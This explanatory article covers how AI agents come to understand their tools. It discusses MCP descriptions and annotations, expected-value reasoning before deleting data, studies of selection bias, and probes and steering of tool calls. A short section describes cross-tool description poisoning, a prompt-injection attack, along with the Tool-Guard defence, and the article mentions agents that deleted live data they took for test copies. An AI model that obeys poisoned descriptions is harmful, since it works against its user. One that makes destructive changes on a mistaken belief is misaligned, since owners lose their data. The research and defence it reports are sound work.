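# How an AI agent's mental model of its tools shapes its decisions, and what happens when that model is wrong

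## What an agent knows about its tools before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. It acts through tools, which are functions outside the language model, such as a web search, a shell command or a database operation. The agent usually didn't write these tools and can't see their code, so it decides how to use them from their names and descriptions, the results of past calls and what it learned in training. These sources give it a mental model of each tool, which is a set of beliefs about what the tool does, needs, changes and returns.

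Here, an agent's "mental model" means the beliefs that an observer can infer from its behaviour. An agent that resends a payment after a timeout, for example, acts as if the first payment had failed or as if paying twice did no harm. Calling this a belief makes no claim about whether the agent experiences anything.

These beliefs matter because a tool runs its code regardless of what the agent expects. Agents have deleted live data after mistaking it for a test copy. Many agents now use tools that their developers did not write, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools and their descriptions to agents. Downloads of MCP's software kits had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

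### From description to call to result

Between the language model and its tools sits a program, the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

1. The harness sends the language model the user's request and a list of tool descriptions.
2. The language model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments.
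3. The harness runs the tool's code.
4. The harness sends everything back: the original messages, the language model's request and the tool's output.
5. The language model calls another tool or finishes.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for the GPT models. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own machines, but the language model still writes a request that other software carries out.

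A tool description is everything the agent sees about a tool in advance. Here is a short invented one, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down for servers:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_dataset",
  "description": "Deletes a dataset and all its records.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "dataset": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Dataset name, e.g. orders_copy"
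      }
    },
    "required": ["dataset"]
  }
}
```

The `delete_dataset` tool has a name, a one-line description and a schema, the machine-readable part that lists the parameters and the values they accept. This schema has one required parameter, a string. To use the tool, the language model writes `delete_dataset` with `orders_copy` as the argument. The server then runs its code and returns a result, such as "Deleted 48,210 records".

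An agent normally doesn't see the code behind a tool. Anthropic tells developers that Claude receives a tool's schema and result but never its implementation. There are exceptions, such as a coding agent that opens a script before running it, but an agent using someone else's server rarely has that option. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this lack of access a visibility gap and illustrate it with a weather tool. The tool is described as a weather lookup, but its code also stores the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An agent reading the description would assume that the call only retrieves the weather. Shi and colleagues call this kind of mismatch description-code inconsistency.

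The descriptions reach the language model as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's interface builds a system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from the tool definitions and whatever the developer has added. OpenAI's interface does much the same. That text takes up space and costs money, so developers have to weigh detail against length. Anthropic urges them to write extremely detailed descriptions, while OpenAI suggests shortening descriptions, among other remedies, when they run into length limits. The agent must guess whatever a developer leaves out or learn it some other way.

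### What a model of a tool contains

To use `delete_dataset` well, an agent would need beliefs about at least the following:

- That the tool exists. A language model can request a tool that no server offers, and MCP has an error for exactly this. The belief can also fall short. Some harnesses hold back rarely used tools until the language model searches for them.
- What it does. This is the main function, the reason to call the tool at all.
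- Its preconditions, meaning whatever must be true before the call can work. The dataset has to exist and the agent needs permission to delete it. In a shopping example from the Model Context Protocol, an agent must create a basket before it can add an item, and the basket may expire. The advice to server authors is to put the expiry rule in the description, where the language model can see it.
- Which values it accepts. The schema covers their form, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to it. But the name of the wrong dataset is as valid a string as the name of the right one.
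- What it changes, and where. An effect is a change that the call makes, and a side effect is a change beyond the result that the agent called the tool for. Scope is how far the effects reach: one table or every table linked to it, this machine or a shared server, the backups or only the working copy.
- Whether anyone can undo the change. A deletion with a backup is a nuisance. Without one it is a destructive action, an action that nobody can take back, like sending a message or making a payment.
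- How failure looks. An MCP server should report a tool's own errors inside the result, with an error flag set to true, so that the language model can see what went wrong and try again. If the server leaves the flag out, the client assumes that the call succeeded.

From the description above, the agent can learn that the tool exists, what it mainly does and the type of its one argument. It can't learn from it whether a backup exists, whether other tables will be deleted too, what happens if somebody is using the data, or whether `orders_copy` is a test copy or the copy that the shop runs on. Whether the agent deletes the dataset or leaves it alone, it will act as if it knew the answer to that last question.

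### MCP's annotations

MCP has a small vocabulary for some of these properties. Besides its name, text and schema, a tool may carry annotations, advisory labels that describe its behaviour to the client, the part of the harness that talks to the server. The schema reference of the Model Context Protocol defines four that concern behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
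|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, as opposed to purely additive ones | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

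The second and third apply only to tools that are not read-only. A call is idempotent if making it several times leaves the same state as making it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees is not. The difference matters a lot when an agent is unsure whether its first attempt went through.

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool modifies its environment, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. In practice, many servers ship without annotations and clients differ in how strictly they follow these defaults, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

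All four are hints, and the protocol doesn't ensure that they are accurate. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give a hint. The Model Context Protocol post points developers who need a guarantee to sandboxes and network controls.

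None of MCP's four hints directly marks whether a change can be undone. MCP contrasts "destructive" changes with "additive" ones, but moving a file to the trash removes something and is easy to reverse, while sending an email only adds a message and can't be taken back. A label on a single tool also can't capture the risks of combining it with others. For example, a tool that searches a mailbox carries a different risk once the same agent also has a tool that sends data out.

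An agent can still be wrong about a tool whose annotations are correct, because annotations are meant for the client. The client can use them to trigger a confirmation dialog without the language model reading them.

### Where the beliefs come from

An agent learns nearly everything it knows about an unfamiliar tool from the tool's description. Anthropic ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in tool performance and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool. In its guide's example, a poor description of a stock-price tool states only what the tool does, while a good one adds that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the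 model gets, which is a good way to check that a description is complete. Both vendors base their advice on experience with their own products, and their guides include no measurements to support it.

Training gives an agent beliefs about some tools before it reads their descriptions. For a few common tools, including a command shell and a text editor, Anthropic publishes fixed schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with custom tools that do the same job. The same familiarity would probably mislead an agent when a tool looks like a well-known one but behaves differently.

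An agent's training can conflict with a tool's description. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched its web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. Engineers corrected this habit, which most likely came from training, by improving the tool's description.

An agent also learns about its tools from earlier use. The harness resends the conversation with each new request, so the agent can see its past calls and their results. If it has seen `delete_dataset` reject a locked dataset, it can take that into account next time. After the conversation ends, this knowledge survives only if something stores it, for instance in a memory file or in a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions, scripts and settings for a kind of task.

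An agent's most recent evidence about a tool is the result of its current call. An agent that expected to delete a test set of 200 records learns from the result "Deleted 48,210 records" that it was wrong, but only after the deletion. When an action can't be undone, the agent has to rely on what it believes before acting.

### Deciding on believed effects

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give this situation a formal shape. They treat the agent as facing a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the true state of the world and must keep a belief state in its place. At step t the agent forms a plan pₜ from its belief bₜ and its goal, and then an action:

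aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ)

The next state of the world follows a probability distribution that depends on the true state sₜ and the action:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent's belief determines its action but not the outcome. The second formula doesn't include the belief, so whether the lights go off depends on the wiring and the network, whatever the agent believed. In Lin and colleagues' account, the belief does influence what the agent perceives at the next step, so a wrong belief can also affect how the agent interprets the result.

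Decision theory adds an idealised rule for choosing. For each available action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total. That total depends on the effects the agent believes the action will have, which may differ from the actual effects.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a dataset called `orders_copy`. If it holds only test data, deleting it gains 1 for slightly better tidiness. If it holds live data, deleting it loses 1,000. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent could also first run a check that always reveals which kind of data it holds.

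| Agent's confidence that it is test data | Value of deleting unchecked | Value with a free perfect check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −9.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 99.99% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the agent is 99% confident that deletion is safe, deleting without checking has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so it does better to leave the data alone and get 0. Checking first lets it delete only when that is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.99, so the agent should check unless doing so would lose it more than 0.99. At 99.99% confidence, deleting without checking is worth 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.90, and the check adds only 0.1. If the agent can't check, it should delete only when its confidence is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

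Now suppose that checking reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, and that the agent is 99.99% confident when the true figure for cases like this one is 99%. By its own estimate, it would lose twice as much by checking as it would save, so it deletes without checking. It expects to gain 0.90 but loses 9.01 on average. An agent with accurate confidence would have run the check and gained 0.79 on average. The overconfident agent's arithmetic was correct, but its overconfidence removed the reason to check. Excess caution does much less harm. An agent that believes 99% when the truth is 99.99% runs a check it did not need and ends up 0.1 worse off on average.

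Nobody has shown that language models compute any of this when they call a tool. The rule is a standard for judging their choices, and researchers have begun to use it that way, though so far on questions rather than deletions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* builds a 2026 test on the same structure. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining to answer earns 0, so a rational agent answers only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1,000, this threshold is 99.9%, as in the deletion example. The test varies the penalty in the prompt and measures how much value the model loses compared with the best decision given its stated confidence. This distinguishes a model whose confidence is wrong from one whose decisions ignore its confidence.

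There is evidence that a language model's confidence affects its decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers asked four language models to rate how likely their own answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. In all four, the ratings predicted when the model would decline to answer. A separate, calibrated measure of confidence improved the prediction, and its correlation with the ratings was only about 0.3 to 0.4. But declining to answer a quiz question is different from declining to delete a dataset, and a model could abstain more often when unsure without considering how much harm a mistake would do.

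## How descriptions decide which tool an agent picks

Before an agent can act on its beliefs about a tool, it has to pick that tool out from the others, and it does so by reading. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, break selection into three steps:

1. The harness searches its stock of tools, which may be very large, for a shortlist that looks relevant to the user's request.
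2. It puts the descriptions of the shortlisted tools into the prompt.
3. The language model reasons about the request and picks a tool.

The harness usually shortlists the tools whose text is closest in meaning to the request. A text encoder, which is a smaller neural network, turns the request and each tool's text into lists of numbers, and the harness keeps the tools whose numbers are closest to those of the request. With only a dozen tools, the harness can skip this step and give the language model all of them. Otherwise, a badly worded description can keep a tool off the shortlist, and the language model is then never given that tool.

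Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, write the final choice as a formula. For a request q, the agent picks

t̂ = argmaxₜ P(t | q, Mₜ)

where Mₜ is the description of tool t. In words, the agent picks the tool that seems most probable given the request and that tool's description. It may also pick no tool, which Wang and colleagues write as ⊥. The tool's code doesn't appear in the formula, so two tools that run the same code under different descriptions can have very different chances.

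This formula is a simplification. A language model writes its request piece by piece and with some randomness, so it doesn't always pick the likeliest tool. The formula also scores each tool only on its own text, but in experiments the choice also depends on a tool's place in the list and the wording of the tools listed near it.

### Long lists, missing tools and invented ones

Tool descriptions share the context window, the limited stretch of text a language model can take in at once, with the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the results of earlier calls. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that MCP sets no limit on how much of this space descriptions can fill, and that an agent connected to many servers can run out of room before it finishes its task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analyses 399 pieces of feedback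 on MCP and reports prompts of about 11,700 tokens (words or parts of words), 40% of them MCP instructions, as well as tools that failed to run because their descriptions were too long. These are complaints rather than measurements, so they don't show how much each added tool worsens selection.

Overlap between tools is a separate problem. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrating agent assigns work to specialised agents. If a developer adds an agent equipped with GitHub's MCP server, the orchestrator can handle every task involving the version-control program git through the command line, the GitHub website or the new GitHub tools. Names often don't distinguish tools. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, many of them generic, like `read_file` or `get_data`.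 Such names become ambiguous when an agent is connected to many servers.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail to select the right tool when it is on the list. In a missed invocation, the agent calls no tool, typically because the description is too vague to match the request. In an erroneous selection, it calls a different tool, typically because that tool's description is so general that it matches requests meant for others. Missed invocations may also be a problem in systems that save space by loading only a short summary at first. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports that language models often ignore available skills, which load this way, unless someone prompts them to use one.

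Sometimes no tool on the list can do the job, and the agent should call none of them. Descriptions need more detail here than in ordinary selection, because the agent has to rule out every tool and so needs to know what each one can't do. Suppose a user wants to cancel a train ticket and the agent has a tool described as "Manages bookings". If the tool handles only hotels, the agent can't tell that from the description and may try it. Wang and colleagues found 2,972 cases in which a description gave no conditions for using the tool, and 1,137 in which it left the tool's boundaries unclear.

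An agent can also request a tool that doesn't exist. The language model writes the tool's name as text, and unless software restricts what it can write, it may produce a name from its training data or one that merely sounds right. Its output is then neither a tool on the list nor ⊥. This is usually the least harmful selection mistake, because the agent gets an error and nothing runs, whereas a real but unsuitable tool does run. Generic names make the two mistakes harder to tell apart, because an agent that expects a familiar `read_file` will often find a tool with that name, which may not behave as the agent expects.

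The controlled experiments on selection mainly show how the wording of a description affects which tool an agent picks. They provide little evidence about how often agents invent tools or force a task onto an unsuitable one, because they always offer at least one tool that can do the job.

### Changing the words and nothing else

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, offered language models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. They started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simplest cases pair a request with one suitable tool. They added a second tool to each case, with an identical interface and an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for whichever tool came first.

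Their measure was the correct usage rate of each tool. This is the share of cases in which the model called the tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. The edits covered:

- assertive phrasing
- claims that somebody actively maintains the tool
- usage examples
- the names of well-known companies
- numerical claims
- the length of the text
- a professional or casual tone
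- the language of the text

Faghih and colleagues found that assertive phrasing had the largest effect of any single edit, with GPT-4.1 choosing assertively described tools up to seven times as often as the originals. Claims of active maintenance also raised usage strongly. With the right edits, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used tools more than ten times as often as the originals. When the team tested the most effective edits against one another on 17 models, assertive phrasing and a combination of several edits did best overall, and maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and reasoning models were vulnerable too.

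The tenfold difference is less alarming than it sounds, because the two tools do the same thing and an agent loses nothing by taking either. A sensible person might also prefer the one that claims to have a maintainer, and any small preference, applied consistently, will produce a large ratio. The experiment shows that language models treat unsupported claims in a description as evidence about the tool. It doesn't show that an agent would pick a tool with a boastful description over one that suits the task better, which is when users would get worse results.

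Near-ties are common in real marketplaces, where several companies sell weather forecasts or translations. Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five such tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and wrote 100 requests per group that all five tools could handle. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. If a model had no preference, each tool would get 20% of the choices. To measure the departure from this they used the total variation distance:

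δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, then δ = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to the other tools to make the split even.

Averaged over the ten groups, δ ranged from 0.28 for ToolLLaMA, an older model trained for tool use, to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same measure for list position ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.44 for DeepSeek R1. The other models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When no tool stood out, the models relied more on list order. Most of them also favoured the same providers, so a provider that one model rarely picks is likely to be picked rarely by the others.

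Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor of the choice, better than the number of parameters or promotional wording. To test whether the text caused the preference, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled or swapped parts of it. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Gemini's choices shifted by an average of 0.34 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Scrambling both the descriptions and the parameter texts shifted them by 0.45. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

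Training also affects which tool a model picks. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with one tool's description raised that tool's share of choices in its group from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give. A linear model with seven features of the tools, including similarity, accounted for less than 40% of the variation in choices. Some of the remaining variation may be visible only in the language model's internals, where researchers also look for signs of a bad tool call.

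Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the bias. A second language model, Qwen3-14B in their test, lists the tools that can handle the request, and the harness picks one of them at random. In the test, 99.6% of the tools the model listed could do the job, and it found 89% of the tools that could. This method spreads the work fairly among equivalent providers, but it wouldn't protect an agent from a tool falsely described as suitable, since the second model reads the same descriptions.

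The models in these experiments and the two studies below all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's most capable models. Blankenstein and colleagues found noticeably less bias in larger models, which is some reason to expect improvement, but the results from Faghih and colleagues suggest that size alone won't remove the problem.

### Eighteen flaws and their effects

Faghih and colleagues mostly tested persuasive additions. Wang and colleagues studied the effects of bad descriptions. They borrowed the term "smell" from software engineering, where it means a sign of weakness that may not be a fault. They identified 18 kinds of smell in four dimensions: functionality, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o-mini helped by comparing descriptions with code.

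The experiment used ten types of server. A language model wrote variants of each server's description, each good or bad on one dimension, while the code stayed the same. Each type of server had 100 requests, ranging from terse ones such as "Read file" to ones that gave a full path and a reason. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested, made every choice in a fresh session. Random identifiers replaced the tools' names, so GPT-4o-mini had to choose from the descriptions alone.

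| Dimension | What a good description does | Selection rate, good | Selection rate, poor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Explains what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | +11.6 |
| Accuracy | Matches the code's behaviour and the meaning of its parameters | 15.9% | 7.1% | +8.8 |
| Completeness | Covers parameters, return values and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | +5.9 |
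| Conciseness | Avoids clutter and needless jargon | 10.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 |

The figures measure how often the model picked the tool, not how often it completed a task. The paper's headline figures of +11.6% and +8.8% are differences in percentage points; a clear description of the tool's function nearly tripled its selection rate. The eight rates add up to 89.4%, so they probably look low because the variants competed with one another.

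GPT-4o-mini chose tools with accurate descriptions more often, even though it couldn't see the code. It might have detected descriptions that contradicted the schema. Otherwise it must have responded to how accurate descriptions read, with their precise parameters and clear limits, and a false description written with the same precision would presumably have done as well. The 8.8-point advantage benefits developers who document their tools properly, but it is no evidence that agents can detect inaccurate descriptions.

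How much each quality mattered depended on how detailed the request was. For the tersest requests, functionality was worth 14.2 points and accuracy 6.3. For the most detailed ones, accuracy was worth 10.0, functionality 9.5 and completeness 8.3, probably because a detailed request gives the model more to compare with the description.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o-mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time. The paper reports this as a 260% increase over a baseline of 20%, which is the share an even split would give, not the server's measured share before the rewrite. Blankenstein and colleagues found that real shares can be far from even, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

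### Why more text can hurt

Hasan and colleagues tested whether the kind of detailed descriptions Anthropic recommends help. They first collected the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three small language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored the descriptions on six components, such as purpose, usage guidelines and limitations. By this scoring, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw, and 56% failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. Companies' official servers did no better than volunteers' servers. For example, the description of PayPal's invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

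They then tested fuller descriptions on a different set of 202 tools from MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, web searching and 3D design. The benchmark's evaluators check the outcome of each task. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions, drawing on records of real calls for limitations and examples. Four language models attempted the tasks.

| Language model | Success, original text | Success, fuller text | Average steps, original | Average steps, fuller |
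|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in task completion across the four models was 5.85 percentage points. Task completion is better evidence than a selection rate that descriptions matter in practice. The median number of steps rose by 67%.

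Fuller descriptions made results worse in 4 of the 24 pairings of a model with a domain (16.67%) and better in 13. Judging by the size of the domains, three of the four losses amount to a single task each, which could easily be chance. The fourth was GLM-4.5 on web searching, which fell from 15 of 55 tasks to 10.

Even that loss may not be due to the descriptions. For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the original scores from the benchmark's earlier publication, and for web searching they had to use a different search server from the one used to produce those scores. Qwen3-Next-80B was the only model they ran themselves under both conditions. It went from solving 36 tasks to solving 49, a statistically significant gain, and took about a quarter fewer steps. Its descriptions were shorter than the other models' because its context window couldn't hold the full versions.

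There is still good reason to think that extra text can do harm, and the clearest example is a tool that looks up historical stock prices. Its new usage guidelines included a useful instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. But a new limitations section added a muddled remark about an unresolved contradiction in the tool's documentation. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the vague statements made the model less certain and diluted the useful ones.

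Longer descriptions can also lead an agent to explore more. The benchmark limits the number of steps, and a median of 17 tasks per model failed despite passing at least 80% of their checks, often because the agent reached the limit. A more detailed description may lead an agent to attend to more requirements than it has enough steps to meet. Longer descriptions also take up more context, though the small effect of conciseness in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that extra wording does limited harm to tool selection.

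Hasan and colleagues found no combination of components that worked best everywhere. For location tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with the full text, at 31%, and scored 20% with only the purpose and guidelines. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five pairings they tested. With so few tasks in each domain, some combination was bound to look best by luck, so these scores aren't a reliable guide to which components to include. The stock-price tool suggests a more modest lesson, that a sentence is worth including if it corrects a guess the agent would otherwise get wrong, and should be cut if its author can't make sense of it.

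### Descriptions written to mislead

A description's wording can sway an agent's choice by accident, but a provider might also exaggerate deliberately to get more business, and an attacker might write a description to steer the agent away from what its user wants. *Think Twice Before You Act* studies one such attack, cross-tool description poisoning, in which one tool's description influences how the agent uses other tools. This can happen even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because it only has to see the description while planning. This is another way the agent's choice depends on the whole list of tools.

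Existing defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that an agent reads) worked poorly against poisoned tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* proposes Tool-Guard, a defence based on isolated planning. When Tool-Guard detects a call that looks suspicious or out of line with the task, it quarantines the tool and stops poisoned descriptions from influencing the agent further. The agent can still use the tool if the task requires it. On two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, Tool-Guard substantially reduced the success rate of attacks, and agents still completed most of their legitimate tasks.

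Isolated planning relies on detecting calls that don't fit the task. It would probably do little about a provider who merely exaggerates, because choosing that provider's weather tool for a weather question looks normal. Faghih and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest basing selection on records of how tools have performed for the same agent or for a wider community of users.

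## What can be read inside the language model before it calls a tool

The selection experiments changed the words that a language model reads and recorded which tool it picked. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can also look for the choice in those numbers before the model writes anything. There is good evidence that the numbers predict which tool a request calls for and whether the model would fail without one, but almost none that they encode what a tool will do, which is the belief that matters most before a deletion or a payment.

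### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Most of the studies below use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its reply from that state.

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect hidden states from many prompts and label each one, for example 1 if the model needed a tool and 0 if it didn't. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the labels:

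p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. A common score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

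A good score shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its hidden state as it runs. A change in behaviour shows that the vector's direction can influence the decision, although the model may normally decide in another way.

### Which tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, read the choice of tool from a model's hidden states without training a classifier. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that should lead to it to get a "tool vector". For a new request, they predicted the tool whose vector was closest in direction to the new hidden state. They tested 12 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. None was a frontier model, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Their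 main prompts gave each tool's name and parameters but no description.

On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, this method found the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests in three instruction-tuned models. The same models picked the right tool 90% to 95% of the time when they wrote the call. A small sentence encoder, given only the request and no list of tools, scored 81%. Wu and colleagues caution that the hidden state may just reflect what the request is about. The encoder has no model of any tool and only needs to place a question about rain near other questions about weather, and a language model's hidden state could carry the same information about topic.

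In an airline customer-service benchmark, where the tools share a topic, a trained probe identified the upcoming call 61% to 89% of the time among five to nine tools, at least 32 percentage points better than always guessing the most common one. The probe worked about as well after the tools' names were replaced with arbitrary tags and the tags were then reassigned. So the signal is more than a broad topic or a familiar name. It could still come from the conversation, since a customer who wants to cancel a flight talks differently from one who wants to book.

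Steering gives stronger evidence that the signal affects the choice. Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α(v₂ − v₁)

Here v₁ belongs to the tool that suits the request, v₂ belongs to the target tool, which the model is steered to call instead, and α sets the strength of the steering. The eight models with at least 4 billion parameters named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs drawn from 15 invented tools when steered, and in at most 1% of pairs when not. Some models then filled in arguments to match the target tool. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate "hello" into French and steered towards a music tool, it requested a song called "hello".

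Part of the model's choice happens before it settles on a word. About two-thirds of the way through Qwen 3 4B, the steering vector switched 125 of 210 pairs, while a vector that only raised the score of the target's name switched 45. Two other models showed the same pattern. At the last layer, most of the steering effect seems to come from making the target's name more likely to come out.

Steering is coarse, though. On real APIs from ToolBench, it reached the right domain, such as finance, in most pairs but the right API in only 23% to 37%. It never switched between two APIs in the same domain, or from `send_email` to `send_message`. This is partly because steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the reply, and these names begin the same way. The strongest sign of a model of the tools came when Wu and colleagues shuffled readable names among the functions but kept the descriptions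 in place. In five of seven language models, steering produced the name the list gave a function, not the name a reader would expect for it. Those models had apparently linked names to functions within the prompt.

Tool vectors can also help predict mistakes. When a request was almost equally close to two of them, the model was more likely to pick the wrong tool. This signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, but these figures are rough because each model made only 13 to 61 errors. The vectors are not a good replacement for the model's own choice. When the predicted calls replaced the model's calls on 20 airline tasks, the effect on the success rate ranged from a 30-point drop to a 5-point gain.

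Other researchers have applied probes to different parts of a tool call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) looks for errors at the last token of a finished call, early enough for a harness to block it. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) decodes which calls depend on the results of other calls.

### Whether to call a tool at all

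Before choosing a tool, a model has to decide whether to call one. Gong, Han and colleagues studied this decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), mainly using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. This model starts every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. They built 500 pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", turned a tool call into a text reply.

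The tool-call vector is the average difference in hidden states at layer 24 between the "write" and "discuss" versions of the requests. Adding it to new "discuss" requests produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from "write" requests prevented every call. The effect was weaker but still large in long telecom-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%.

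Gong and colleagues found that the prompt had already made a tool call likely and that the verb "discuss" suppressed it. Certain features, which are recurring patterns in the model's computation, push the hidden state away from calling a tool. Analysis verbs such as "discuss" activate these features strongly, while execution verbs such as "write" mostly have little effect on the existing tendency. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis requests from zero to 25.5%, so those five account for only part of the effect.

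The tendency to call comes mainly from the format template, the part of the prompt that shows how to write a tool call. With the full prompt, the probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for analysis requests. With only the template and no tool listed, it was above 0.99 for both. Without the template, it was almost zero. A model can therefore begin a tool call without any belief about what a tool does, because the prompt shows how to write one. Adding the tool's schema made the decision more sensitive to the request, but filler text of the same length had some of that effect.

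The same pattern appeared in seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, though the vector transferred poorly in one of them, Granite-3.3-8B.

When a model reasons before acting, its visible reasoning might only justify a decision it has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) investigates this for tool calls by suppressing or injecting the decision signal and checking how the reasoning changes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when gpt-oss-20b settles on a move in a simpler task, navigating a grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six switches. The first half of the reasoning therefore evidently affected the choice, but much of the rest came after the decision.

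### Whether the model needs a tool

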